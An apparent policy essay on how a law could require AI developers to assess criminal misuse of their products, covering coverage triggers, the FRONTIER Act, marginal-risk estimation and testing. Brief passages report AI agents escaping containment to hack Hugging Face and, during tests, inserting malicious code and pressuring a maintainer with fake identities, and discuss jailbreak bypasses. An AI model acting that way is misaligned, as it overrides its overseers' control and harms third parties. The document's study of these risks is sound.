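A capability trigger would apply the duty to any system that passes a set test, whatever it cost to make. In principle this is the most sensible approach, because it treats the two agents alike. But the developer has to test the system to learn whether the duty applies, so the first test has to be cheap. The developer also can't be sure before training whether the system will be covered, and that certainty is one of the things California wants from a definition. The test also has to suit the product, because a coding and biology exam would not detect the risks of a voice cloner.

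The test also has to come after a model's later training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before that training. According to Radar Digital, they later scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Anyone who tested them only after pretraining would have thought they were nearly the same model. For the separate problem of pacing AI development, Anthropic proposes to look at the capabilities of finished models, their ability to escape monitoring, and the share of AI development work that AI does. A duty to assess misuse could also look at the capabilities of finished models, but somebody would have to add tests for scams.

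Older bills on automated decisions base coverage on a system's intended use. This works when a developer's customers do what they claim to be doing, but it works badly for crime, because systems that criminals could use are often intended for legal purposes. AI agents are intended for office work, image generators for art, and voice cloners for audiobooks. A better version would base coverage on what a product does. For example, it could cover any product that "makes a convincing copy of an identifiable person's voice", which describes a voice cloner however the company advertises it.

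Lastly, Congress could apply the duty to products of a kind that criminals are known to use. This is the only trigger based directly on criminal use, and it would cover some small companies but not all. It would apply only after criminals had started using a kind of product, so it would have missed the first voice cloner. Someone would also have to decide which products are similar enough to be covered. Criminals use email and spreadsheets too, so the duty would have to be limited to products that matter to the crime in a way ordinary software doesn't.

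| System | Over 10^26 operations | Michigan's spending test | Measured capability | Intended use | Known criminal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a test covers scams | No | Yes, if criminals have used earlier agents |
| Second agent | No | Yes | Yes, if a test covers scams | No | Yes, if criminals have used earlier agents |
| Image generator | No | No | Only with a test on images of real people | No | Yes |
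| Voice cloner | No | No | Only with a listening test | No | Yes |

A combination of criteria would probably work best. General-purpose models could be covered based on spending or capability, and narrower products based on whether their functions appear on a short official list, which Commerce would update as criminals change their methods. Start-ups could then tell whether they are covered with almost as much certainty as large laboratories can from their compute.

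### What the FRONTIER Act counts as a catastrophe

Of the four systems, only the first agent would be subject to the FRONTIER Act, and its developer would have to consider only catastrophic risks. Besides crossing the bill's threshold of more than 50 casualties, or $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident, such a risk has to be foreseeable, and the model has to contribute materially to the harm. The incident must also arise in one of three ways:

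- The model gives help that isn't publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- The model acts with no meaningful human oversight or intervention, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Theft includes theft by false pretenses, which takes in a good deal of fraud.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

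Murder, extortion and theft therefore count only when nobody is really supervising the model. Suppose a gang uses the first agent to extort money from hospitals. If a gang member reads each demand and decides whom to threaten next, he is providing human oversight, and the extortion doesn't count unless the agent also helped with a cyber weapon. If the gang gives the agent one instruction and leaves it alone for a week, the extortion might count. This rule makes sense in a law about AI systems acting on their own, though it would be strange in a law about crime.

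The definition also leaves out some very serious crimes. If a model helped a gunman plan an attack that killed 60 people, the developer would apparently have had no duty to consider that risk, because guns aren't on the list of weapons and the gunman carried out the attack himself.

The single-incident requirement excludes most of the remaining cases. Suppose the gang leaves the agent to run a scam unsupervised, and it takes $5,000 from each of 40,000 pensioners, $200 million in all. The bill doesn't define an incident. A prosecutor might charge this as one scheme, but the developer could fairly describe it as 40,000 incidents. Even as one incident, the loss would be only a fifth of the $1 billion threshold. Sexual images are even less likely to be covered, because making them isn't among the offenses, and the humiliation they cause is not property damage and probably not a "serious injury."

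The bill also excludes from the model's contribution any information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is a foundation model. A developer therefore couldn't excuse dangerous output just by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The wording on weapons weakens this rule because it covers only help that is "not publicly available", and free chatbots are publicly available. Congress would need to fix that wording before extending the definition to fraud, because nearly every developer could point to a rival chatbot that gives the same help.

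California's AI safety law sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state concluded that the attack didn't meet that threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule is broader because it includes any loss of control over a frontier model, with no minimum harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack under that rule if the models were above the compute line. But a report comes after the damage, and the bill's assessments before release would still cover only catastrophes.

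### What a law about ordinary crime would need

To make the FRONTIER Act cover ordinary crime, Congress would have to delete the words about human oversight and also write several new provisions, starting with a list of offenses. The bill names murder, assault, extortion and theft without citing any statute. That is tolerable when the threshold is 50 casualties, but much less so when a company has to decide whether one faked photograph counts. A sensible list might include fraud, identity theft, extortion, computer intrusion, stalking, child sexual abuse images and intimate images published without consent. Britain gives online services a similar list. Adding every federal crime would be a mistake, because companies would respond with hundreds of pages of boilerplate.

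General-purpose tools need their own rule because they could help with so many crimes. The laboratory's agents, for example, can write letters and look things up, and nearly every crime on the list involves one or the other. The law could have the developer screen the whole list quickly, then study only the offenses where the system gives much more help than ordinary software. It would also have to divide the assessment when one company builds on another's model. If the voice-cloning company rents its speech model, the supplier knows what the model can do, while the company knows who is buying. Each could assess its own part, as long as the supplier is required to share its findings with the company.

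The law could use the FRONTIER Act's standard of a "foreseeable and material risk" to decide what a developer should have foreseen, but it should say what the developer has to read and test before calling a crime unforeseeable. A scam call to a grandmother in her grandson's voice is plainly foreseeable for the voice cloner, but a customer faking a dying man's voice to cheat his relatives out of an inheritance may not be. The inheritance fraud will look obvious once it makes the news, so the fair test is what a careful company could have known on the day of release from published crime reports, complaints about similar products and a few days of trying to misuse its own product.

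Products also change after release. The FRONTIER Act would require a new transparency report for a "substantial modification", a significant change in deployment that calls for a new risk assessment. Examples include letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights (its trained parameters) and adding a feature. Officials would write more exact criteria later. This is a good start because it covers how people get access to the model as well as the model itself. For crime, the criteria should go further. If the voice-cloning company stops checking customers' identities or makes the service free, that may help swindlers more than a new version would. Officials should also count small changes together, because otherwise a company could make ten minor updates without ever needing a new assessment.

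Open-weight models are the hardest case. Someone can download the image generator, remove its filter, train it on photographs of one woman and post the result under a false name, without ever writing an assessment. The FRONTIER Act covers copies only in emergencies. An order against a frontier model would normally also apply to altered versions of it and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, which leaves out the anonymous poster. For ordinary crime, the start-up would have to assess the likely alterations before it releases the weights. A business that sells an altered version could reasonably be required to assess its changes.

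### A narrow or a wide scope

One argument for a narrow scope is clarity. Reason Foundation warns that if five or ten more states adopt their own definitions of the frontier, developers will face a patchwork that is increasingly hard to comply with, and it would prefer a single shared definition. A rule for a few large companies is also easier to enforce, since officials who received five thousand assessments would probably check only that each form was complete. And the worst outcomes are so much worse than a scam that a new regulator with a small staff might be right to address them first.

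A narrow federal law could still let states address ordinary crime. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate how businesses and individuals use AI and to protect minors, but would bar them from setting new rules for developers on catastrophic risk from frontier models. A state could probably still require a voice-cloning company to assess the risk of its product being used for fraud, though a company might well challenge that requirement in court.

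The argument for a wide scope is that most crime would fall outside a narrow one. Ordinary criminals choose tools for price and convenience, so a law that covered only the most expensive models would miss much of what they use, however well officials enforced it. Narrow laws are also hard to widen later. Governor Newsom vetoed Scott Wiener's broader bill before signing the law that didn't cover the Hugging Face attack, and Wiener told Pho that the governor should have signed the original.

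The case for wide coverage is stronger for adding crimes than for adding companies. The largest developers have the staff to add fraud, extortion and sexual images to what they already assess, and this would not extend the requirement to any new companies. Small companies should be covered more gradually, starting with those whose products copy a real person's voice or appearance. An assessment of a few pages might be enough for most of them.

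## Estimating how much crime a system would add

Once a law has settled which crimes count, each developer has to estimate how much more of them its product would cause. The most detailed official advice is in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has since become CAISI. The institute issued this second draft in January 2025, days before President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. NIST took comments until March 15, 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists the agency as still processing them. There appears to be no final version.

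The draft's advice would have been voluntary. It covers general-purpose models, and its examples of misuse include weapons, hacking, child sexual abuse images, and intimate images published without consent. The method also works for fraud and for the voice cloner, although the draft doesn't list fraud as an example and the voice cloner is too specialized for the draft to cover.

### Offenders and the tasks they face

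The draft's method starts with "threat profiles", which a developer writes before training the model. Each profile names a kind of offender, the chain of tasks he has to complete, which of those tasks the model would help with, and the harm that would follow.

One profile for the voice cloner might be a small gang that defrauds grandparents by phone. The gang has to find elderly people with grandchildren, get a recording of a grandson, clone his voice, make the call, keep the grandparent from calling the real grandson, collect the money and launder it. The cloner does the third task and makes the fourth easier, but doesn't help with the other five. A jealous man who fakes a recording of his former girlfriend needs a separate profile, because he has one victim and no money to collect or launder.

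Listing the tasks shows what limits the offender. A better voice won't earn the gang much if it already reaches more victims willing to pay than its couriers can collect from, but it could earn the gang much more if most grandmothers hang up because the voice sounds wrong. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that criminals may also have existing tools that suit them better than a new model. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) applies this task-by-task approach to hacking, dividing an attack into seven steps and assessing how much AI adds to each.

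The idea of measuring only what a model adds became popular in AI policy during the debate over open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) proposed six steps: identifying the threat, describing the existing risk and the existing defenses, looking for evidence of added risk, considering how easily defenses could adapt, and stating the assumptions. The paper then scored seven earlier analyses of misuse against these steps. Four offered no evidence of added risk, including those on hacking and on spear-phishing (deceptive messages tailored to one victim). Only the analyses of voice-cloning scams and child sexual abuse images addressed all six steps, at least in part. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the other five couldn't by themselves show that open models increased the risk, but not that those analyses were wrong.

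Existing defenses matter more than people tend to expect in determining how much crime a system would add. An email filter that catches a fraudulent message will often catch it whether a person or a model wrote it, but no similar defense protects a woman whose neighbor uses a model to alter her photograph.

### The formula

For a crime that costs its victims money, the basic calculation is short:

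Harm = attempts × success rate × average loss per success

Added harm = harm with the system − harm without it

The figures in this example are invented. Without any voice-cloning tool, scammers make 100,000 fraudulent calls a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $5,000, for a total of $5 million. With the company's new tool, they make 150,000 calls a year because each call takes less preparation, and 1.5% succeed because the voice is convincing. Victims now lose $11.25 million a year, so the tool has added $6.25 million to annual losses.

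| Tools available | Calls per year | Success rate | Loss per success | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cloning tool | 100,000 | 1% | $5,000 | $5 million |
| A rival's tool | 140,000 | 1.4% | $5,000 | $9.8 million |
| The new tool | 150,000 | 1.5% | $5,000 | $11.25 million |

Because the factors multiply, a company that measures only one of them can miss most of the harm. If it tested how many listeners the new voice fools but assumed the number of calls would stay at 100,000, it would predict $2.5 million in added losses, 40% of the true figure.

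The most thorough published attempt at this kind of calculation, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models nine types of hacking attack. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected harm. No single factor explained most of the increase across the nine, so a developer can't safely measure only one. Damage per attack can rise, for instance, if AI lets criminals go after richer victims.

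The formula can also overestimate how much crime a system would add. Some of the extra 50,000 calls might come from fraudsters who used to send fake invoices and have switched to the phone. Voice fraud would then rise by $6.25 million, but total fraud would rise by less. A careful assessment would cover the crimes that offenders are likely to give up as well as the one they take up.

### Choosing the baseline

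In the example, the new tool adds $6.25 million in losses if no cloning tool existed before it. If a rival already sells a slightly worse one, victims are losing $9.8 million without the new tool, which adds only $1.45 million. The product and its users are the same in both calculations, but the change of baseline cuts the estimated harm by more than three quarters.

Both figures are correct. The $1.45 million is what victims would save if this company alone kept its product off the market, and the $6.25 million is what cloning costs them altogether. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call the first comparison "post-AI", because it counts the riskiest models already available, and the second "pre-AI". They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies were inconsistent about which comparison they used. GovAI's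 *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists other possible comparisons, including with human performance and with the company's own previous model. The last of these would favor a company that releases often, since each version is only a little better than the one before.

Official texts also differ on the baseline. The NIST draft tells developers to count existing models among the tools criminals already have, so its baseline is post-AI. The FRONTIER Act's baseline is closer to pre-AI, at least for information, because the act doesn't let a developer excuse an output on the grounds that a rival's chatbot would provide it too.

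A post-AI baseline lets each company cite the other's product to reduce the harm attributed to its own. Once the new tool is on sale, the rival can say that its own inferior cloner adds nothing, since any swindler who lost access to it would switch to the new one. The newcomer is then held responsible for $1.45 million, the rival for zero, and nobody for the remaining $4.8 million. The problem grows if companies also include in the baseline products they expect rivals to release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each developer might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

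Small additions can pile up in the same way. Suppose the law requires a special review for any product that adds more than $2 million a year in losses, measured against what is already on the market. Each year for five years, a different company releases a cloner that adds $1.45 million to annual losses. None gets a review, and annual losses rise from $5 million to $12.25 million. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" problem, in which the total rises without anyone noticing.

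Some critics would drop the concept of marginal risk. A participant in the LessWrong thread *marginal risk is bs* argues that it has become an institutional way to justify unacceptable risks. That is a fair complaint about companies that report only the smaller figure. But an official deciding whether to block one product needs to know whether blocking it would help anyone, and she can learn that only from the post-AI figure.

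The government should require both figures and fix the pre-AI date in law so that companies can't keep moving it forward. It should also add up the total across companies, because no one else is well placed to do so.

### Subtracting the safeguards

The example so far assumes that the company does nothing to stop swindlers. Suppose it checks customers' identities and asks for proof that the speaker agreed. Some swindlers give up, so calls rise only to 120,000 and the success rate only to 1.3%. Losses come to $7.8 million, and the residual added harm is $2.8 million instead of $6.25 million.

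The company should subtract only the harm that the safeguards will still prevent after criminals have tried to get around them. If a way around the checks spreads after four months, the average added harm over the first year goes back up to $5.1 million. The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls safeguards "often brittle" and says there are few ways to judge how well they work in real conditions. Red-teaming, the usual method, gives a company some idea of how hard the safeguards are to get past.

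Rivals complicate this step too. With no other cloner on the market, the checks save victims $3.45 million a year. If a rival's unprotected tool is available, swindlers the company turns away will go there, losses will settle at $9.8 million, and the checks will save only $1.45 million. A company that spends $2 million a year on the checks could conclude they are no longer worth the money. The rival could reason the same way about adding its own checks. According to GovAI, some frontier developers have written this reasoning into their safety policies, which let them weaken protections if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

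For an open-weight release, the company can't lower its estimate to reflect account checks or monitoring. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that decentralized release makes it harder to track how far a model has spread and what people use it for, so the company will also struggle to correct its estimate later.

### What the crime figures can and can't show

A real assessment would need actual figures for the baseline. For the United States, the best starting point is the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. People filed just over a million complaints in 2025 and reported losing $20.9 billion. The FBI labeled 22,364 of these complaints "AI related", with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses.

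Investment scams accounted for $632 million of that. Another $30 million came from business email compromise, in which scammers trick a company into wiring them money, often by posing as an executive. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to "distress" scams, which include calls that imitate a grandson's voice.

The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. It would count a victim of a fake "AI trading" fund whose operators never used a language model, and miss a victim who never suspected that a scammer's voice was cloned. The label probably misses more cases than it wrongly includes, and the FBI believes that many victims of investment scams don't realize how far AI was involved. The figures also can't show a trend, since 2025 was the first year the FBI used the label. The breakdown by type of crime adds up to only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints, which makes it less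 useful to a developer who needs a figure for one crime.

Dollar losses understate the harm of some of the worst offenses. The AI-related complaints include 214 about crimes against children, with combined losses of $9,866. A formula that counted only money would rate those crimes as almost harmless. The complaints also include 16 about ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), with no recorded losses, partly because some organizations never tell the FBI what an attack cost them. An assessment of the image generator would have to count victims instead and estimate how badly each kind of image hurts them.

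Sexual images of children are counted more reliably. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it taken down, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Its analysts examine the videos themselves, so the count doesn't depend on what victims suspect. But it varies with where the analysts look and what the public reports, and it misses anything that offenders make and keep to themselves.

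AI companies can see what a criminal typed, which neither the police nor the victims can. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent in a campaign of data theft and extortion against at least 17 organizations. Reports like this are useful for threat profiles because they are good evidence of how offenders work, but they are poor evidence of how many offenders there are. Companies publish selected cases, and a company that investigates harder will look worse than one that doesn't. Europol, the European Union's police agency, also mostly describes methods. In its 2025 assessment of organized crime, which draws on intelligence from national police forces, it warns that AI is making gangs faster and harder to catch, but a developer couldn't use that warning to calculate how much crime a system would add.

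Even a perfect count of crimes involving AI wouldn't show how many would have happened without it. In *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, Luu and Samuel (2025) tried to measure the added crime directly. They used weekly reports of malicious internet addresses from one website and of cryptocurrency scams from another, and fitted separate trends to the periods before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In both cases the second trend started higher, by about 1.1 million reports a week (roughly a quarter) for malicious addresses and about 720 a week (roughly three quarters) for crypto scams.

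ChatGPT probably didn't cause all of this. Criminals would have needed time to learn to use it, so a gradual climb would be more convincing than a sudden jump. The crypto exchange FTX had collapsed less than three weeks before the release, which may have led many more people to report scams. Luu and Samuel checked that the price of Bitcoin didn't explain the rise in crypto scams, but this wouldn't rule out the effect of a scandal. Their results are consistent with AI adding either a lot of crime or very little in those first months. They are also about the arrival of chatbots in general, while a developer has to forecast the effect of one more product.

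### Giving a range instead of a number

With inputs this weak, a single figure would be misleading. The voice-cloning company might believe that its tool will lead to between 120,000 and 250,000 calls, and that between 1.1% and 2% of them will succeed. The tool adds $1.6 million if both numbers are at the low end of their ranges and $20 million if both are at the high end.

The estimate of the number of calls is likely to be the worst of these. Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts how much AI would change each factor in one type of attack. The experts answered twice, with a discussion in between. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chance of success. The researchers also tried using language models in place of experts, and the models often predicted smaller increases in the quantities than the humans did. Murray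 and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, but publish them so that specialists can see where they disagree.

This makes a misuse law harder to design, because the number of calls is the factor that a laboratory can't test. The best remedy may be the NIST draft's modest suggestion that developers keep a record comparing their past predictions with what happened. If a company predicted $3 million in losses from its last voice cloner and police later traced $12 million to it, a reviewer would have reason to suspect that its next prediction might also be too low.

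A company that hosts its own tool can also refine its estimate by releasing the tool gradually. It could start with 1,000 customers, see how many misuse it, and revise the range before letting in everyone else. The image generator's developer can't do this once the weights are public.

### Deciding whether to release

The last step is to compare the estimate with a standard, such as a fixed limit. Ziosi and colleagues give examples of fixed limits from older industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing shouldn't exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. These limits work because engineers have decades of data on machines that change slowly, and because causes of failure such as metal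 fatigue, unlike criminals, don't adapt to get around safety rules.

AI developers mostly set limits on what a model can do rather than on the harm it is likely to cause, and they rarely set limits for ordinary crime. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most company frameworks concentrate on weapons, hacking and autonomous behavior, and only a minority cover dangers such as child sexual exploitation. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories based on expected harm and fixes the response to each in advance. For voice cloners, the law might require only a published assessment if added losses were expected to be below $1 million, identity checks if they were between $1 million and $10 million, and a restricted release if they were higher.

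Tiers prevent a company from inventing its response after seeing the result. But the cloner's range of $1.6 million to $20 million spans two tiers. A regulator could require companies to use the top of the range, which would reward them for collecting better data. But this would also push nearly every new kind of product into the highest tier, because nobody has data on it yet.

The main alternative to a fixed limit is the FRONTIER Act's test of whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The U.S. House text weighs each by how likely and how large it is, and Congress could extend the test to crime by changing one phrase. The test is appealing because a fixed limit would treat a voice cloner that gives thousands of patients their voices back the same as one that makes prank calls.

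But the test would block almost no systems if it were applied to fraud. If publishers and patients gain $30 million a year from the cloner, it passes even at the top of the range. A general-purpose model with hundreds of millions of users would pass by a very large margin. The people who lose their savings are also mostly not the people who benefit from the cloner. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is great or when harms can't be priced.

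With perfect data, a company would still pass the test whenever the benefits exceeded the harm, even if it could cheaply prevent much of the harm that remained. Suppose the identity checks, which would save victims $3.45 million on the central estimate, cost $200,000 a year. The company could drop them and still pass.

Safety engineers' older rule of reducing a risk until further reduction is no longer reasonably practicable handles this better, and it can be applied with much less precise data. At the bottom of the range, checks that prevented the same proportion of fraud would save victims almost $900,000 a year, or about $290,000 if swindlers got around them after four months. Either amount is more than the checks cost, so the company can decide on them even though it can't estimate the fraud its tool will add to within a factor of ten.

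So neither a fixed limit nor the benefits test could decide most releases on today's figures, but a duty to adopt every safeguard that is clearly worth its cost could apply now. The duty should measure added crime against the pre-AI baseline, or companies could again argue that their system adds little because a rival without safeguards is already available. For a few crimes, Congress would also need a flat prohibition. If an image generator produces sexual images of children on request, its developer shouldn't be allowed to justify releasing it by citing the benefits to artists.

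## Testing a model for criminal uses

Tests before release can supply some of the numbers needed to estimate added crime, but not the number of attempts. Different kinds of test measure different things, so a law that required only "testing" would let each company choose the kind most likely to produce reassuring results.

### Question sets and simulated tasks

The cheapest test is a fixed set of questions or requests. Some sets measure what a model knows, such as whether it can spot the mistake in a laboratory procedure. Others measure how often it refuses to help with a crime. A company can run thousands of questions overnight and repeat them on every new version, so these sets are good for detecting changes between versions. But a correct answer may be no use to a criminal, and a model that refuses a request may comply when the request is reworded.

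Refusals also vary by chance. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, someone who asks ten times has about a 65% chance of getting help at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. Testers should therefore ask each question many times and report how often the model helped.

In a simulated task, the model has to do the work itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tests hacking with puzzles from security competitions and with small imitation networks that the model has to break into. The paper treats a poor score as strong evidence that a model lacks key skills. A good score is weaker evidence of danger, because real networks are more complicated. For the large laboratory's agent, a simulated task might be a whole romance scam with a second model playing the victim, although the second model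 might be more trusting or more suspicious than a real person.

Simulations can also go wrong. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research organization, disclosed that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project during its routine tests and had created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). If Congress makes companies test agents for criminal uses, it will also need rules on containing the tests.

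### Testing the safeguards

Red-teaming can prove that a safeguard fails and measure how much effort a bypass takes, but it can't prove that a safeguard works, since the next tester might find a way through. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the institute's search for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways around a model's safety rules. Every system the institute tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass, but the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase.

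Those extra hours protect people less than they seem to if whoever finds a bypass shares it, because others can then use it without repeating the work. A misuse assessment should report how long the experts took to find a bypass and how quickly the company can close one after learning of it.

Identity checks and account monitoring need a different kind of test. The voice-cloning company could hire people to open accounts and behave like swindlers, then count how many it catches. It also has to count the honest customers it flags by mistake. Suppose it has 10,000 customers, 100 of them swindlers, and its monitoring catches 80% of the swindlers but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would flag 80 swindlers and 198 honest people. A company that closed every flagged account would soon face pressure to loosen the system, so the assessment should also include the rate at which honest customers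 are flagged.

After release, monitoring shows what people do with a product, including uses that no tester imagined. It is the only one of these methods that records what actual criminals do. But it comes too late to inform the first release, and the company sees only the part of a crime that involves its product. For example, it may know that an account cloned thirty voices but not whether anyone lost money.

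Police also see how criminals use AI. In a report covered by UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI crime taskforce*, the institute, a British research center, urged police to log which AI tools criminals misuse and to keep the records in a central database. The Turing Institute also wanted the AI Security Institute to make fraud an immediate priority in its misuse testing. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* lists a related recommendation that police intelligence should systematically inform AI testing. This would help American developers too, because a test based on last year's scams may miss newer ones.

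### Uplift studies

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. It comes closest to measuring what the system adds, because the group without it provides a baseline.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The trial gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, with no instruction except on safety, on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One randomly assigned group of 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety classifiers switched off.

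Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without AI. This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

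The trial was too small to show that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. Its results do, however, make a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial on hacking, which the research organization RAND ran for the AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, half of them using AI, attempted three simulated attacks. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical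 skills. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

AI helped the novices most with the first steps. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave the novices some basic skills and the motivation to continue. If so, the main danger may be that more people try hacking, which would raise the number of attempts in the harm formula more than the success rate. A trial can't measure that increase in attempts well, because everyone in it has already agreed to take part.

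Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to report how much uplift their models provide. This is a good idea and close to the central requirement of a misuse duty, but a badly written rule would reward weak studies. A company that tested 20 people would almost certainly find "no significant effect", whatever its product did. The law should make companies report the largest effect their study couldn't rule out. The biology trial, for example, would have to report that AI might multiply success on a typical task by as much as 2.6.

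Crimes that rarely succeed are especially hard to study this way. In the earlier example, 1% of scam calls worked without a cloner, 1.4% with a rival's cloner and 1.5% with the new one. By the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm), the company would need about 7,700 people in each group to tell 1% from 1.5%, and about 224,000 in each to tell 1.4% from 1.5%. It couldn't ethically run real scams on any of them. It would have to measure something easier, such as whether listeners can pick out the fake voice, and then guess how that affects how often calls succeed.

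Uplift studies are also slow. Participants in the biology trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or more than 22,000 hours in total. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a stronger model before the trial ended, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after that. A company can't run a trial like this before every release. It would be more sensible to run large trials every year or two for each type of product, perhaps with public money, and to test the versions in between with question sets and simulated tasks.

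### Phishing and scams

Fraud is easier to study than virus-making in one respect, because researchers can send people deceptive but harmless messages and count who falls for them. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) reports such a test with 101 participants in four groups. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click a link, while emails by human experts and emails that an AI tool researched and wrote by itself each got 54%. Emails the AI produced with a person's help got 56%.

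These rates are rough because each group had only about 25 people. The true rate for the automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 73%. A click alone also doesn't mean a loss, since the victim still has to type in a password or send money.

The AI only matched the experts, but it could still add a lot of fraud. If a gang that could write 20 tailored emails a day by hand can now send 2,000 with the same success rate, it has a hundred times as many chances. But Heiding and colleagues also found that a language model could recognize phishing emails, scoring well above 90% with few false alarms, so better filters might stop many of the extra messages.

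In a later study of older people, Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen tested whether six models would write phishing emails. The resulting messages deceived 11% of their senior volunteers, according to *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026). The two experiments used different messages, so the drop from the earlier 54% doesn't show that older people are harder to fool. The 11% also doesn't show what AI added, because that would require the rate for messages written without it.

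Mai and colleagues at the AI Security Institute ran the most detailed of these studies on common crime. With advice from police and fraud officials, they wrote sets of twelve requests about romance scams, impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. Each set followed the crime from planning to avoiding detection and reaching more victims. They put the requests to 14 models in 20,088 tests, and another AI model graded the answers on two six-point scales. One scale measured how ready the answer was to use in a crime, and the other measured how far it went beyond what a web search would find.

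On the first scale, 88.5% of the answers were refusals, generic information or nothing. On the second, 67.5% were no better than basic search results. But 5.6% of the answers contained material that a scammer could use immediately. For two models whose safeguards had been removed, the figure was 22.5%.

Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave fraudsters relatively little help unless they worked hard to get around the safeguards. That seems right for the average answer, but a fraudster can keep the one good script out of twenty and use it on hundreds of people. The study had no group of people using an ordinary search engine, so its comparison with the web depends on experts' judgment of what a search would find. It also tested only the advice a model gives the criminal, and an agent that talks to victims for days could be dangerous even if its advice is mediocre.

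### Why results don't carry over from one crime to another

A regulator can learn almost nothing about voice scams from the biology trial. Participants had to handle cells and tiny amounts of liquid, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because they needed to see how people do these things. A scammer mainly needs convincing words or a convincing voice, which the model produces directly. A hacker falls between the two because he needs technical skill but can see at once whether an attempt worked, so he and the model can keep correcting their mistakes.

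A sexual image generated by a model can itself be illegal. A man who wants a fake nude photograph of his neighbor has nothing difficult left to do after the image generator makes it. A tester can check whether the product makes such pictures, so an eight-week trial to see whether the man gets better at making them would be pointless.

The most important measure also depends on the crime. One success with a biological weapon could be a catastrophe, so a trial that measures the chance of success captures much of the danger. The harm from fraud depends far more on the number of attempts. A model that made each attempt almost free could increase fraud without changing the success rate, and it would look harmless in such a trial.

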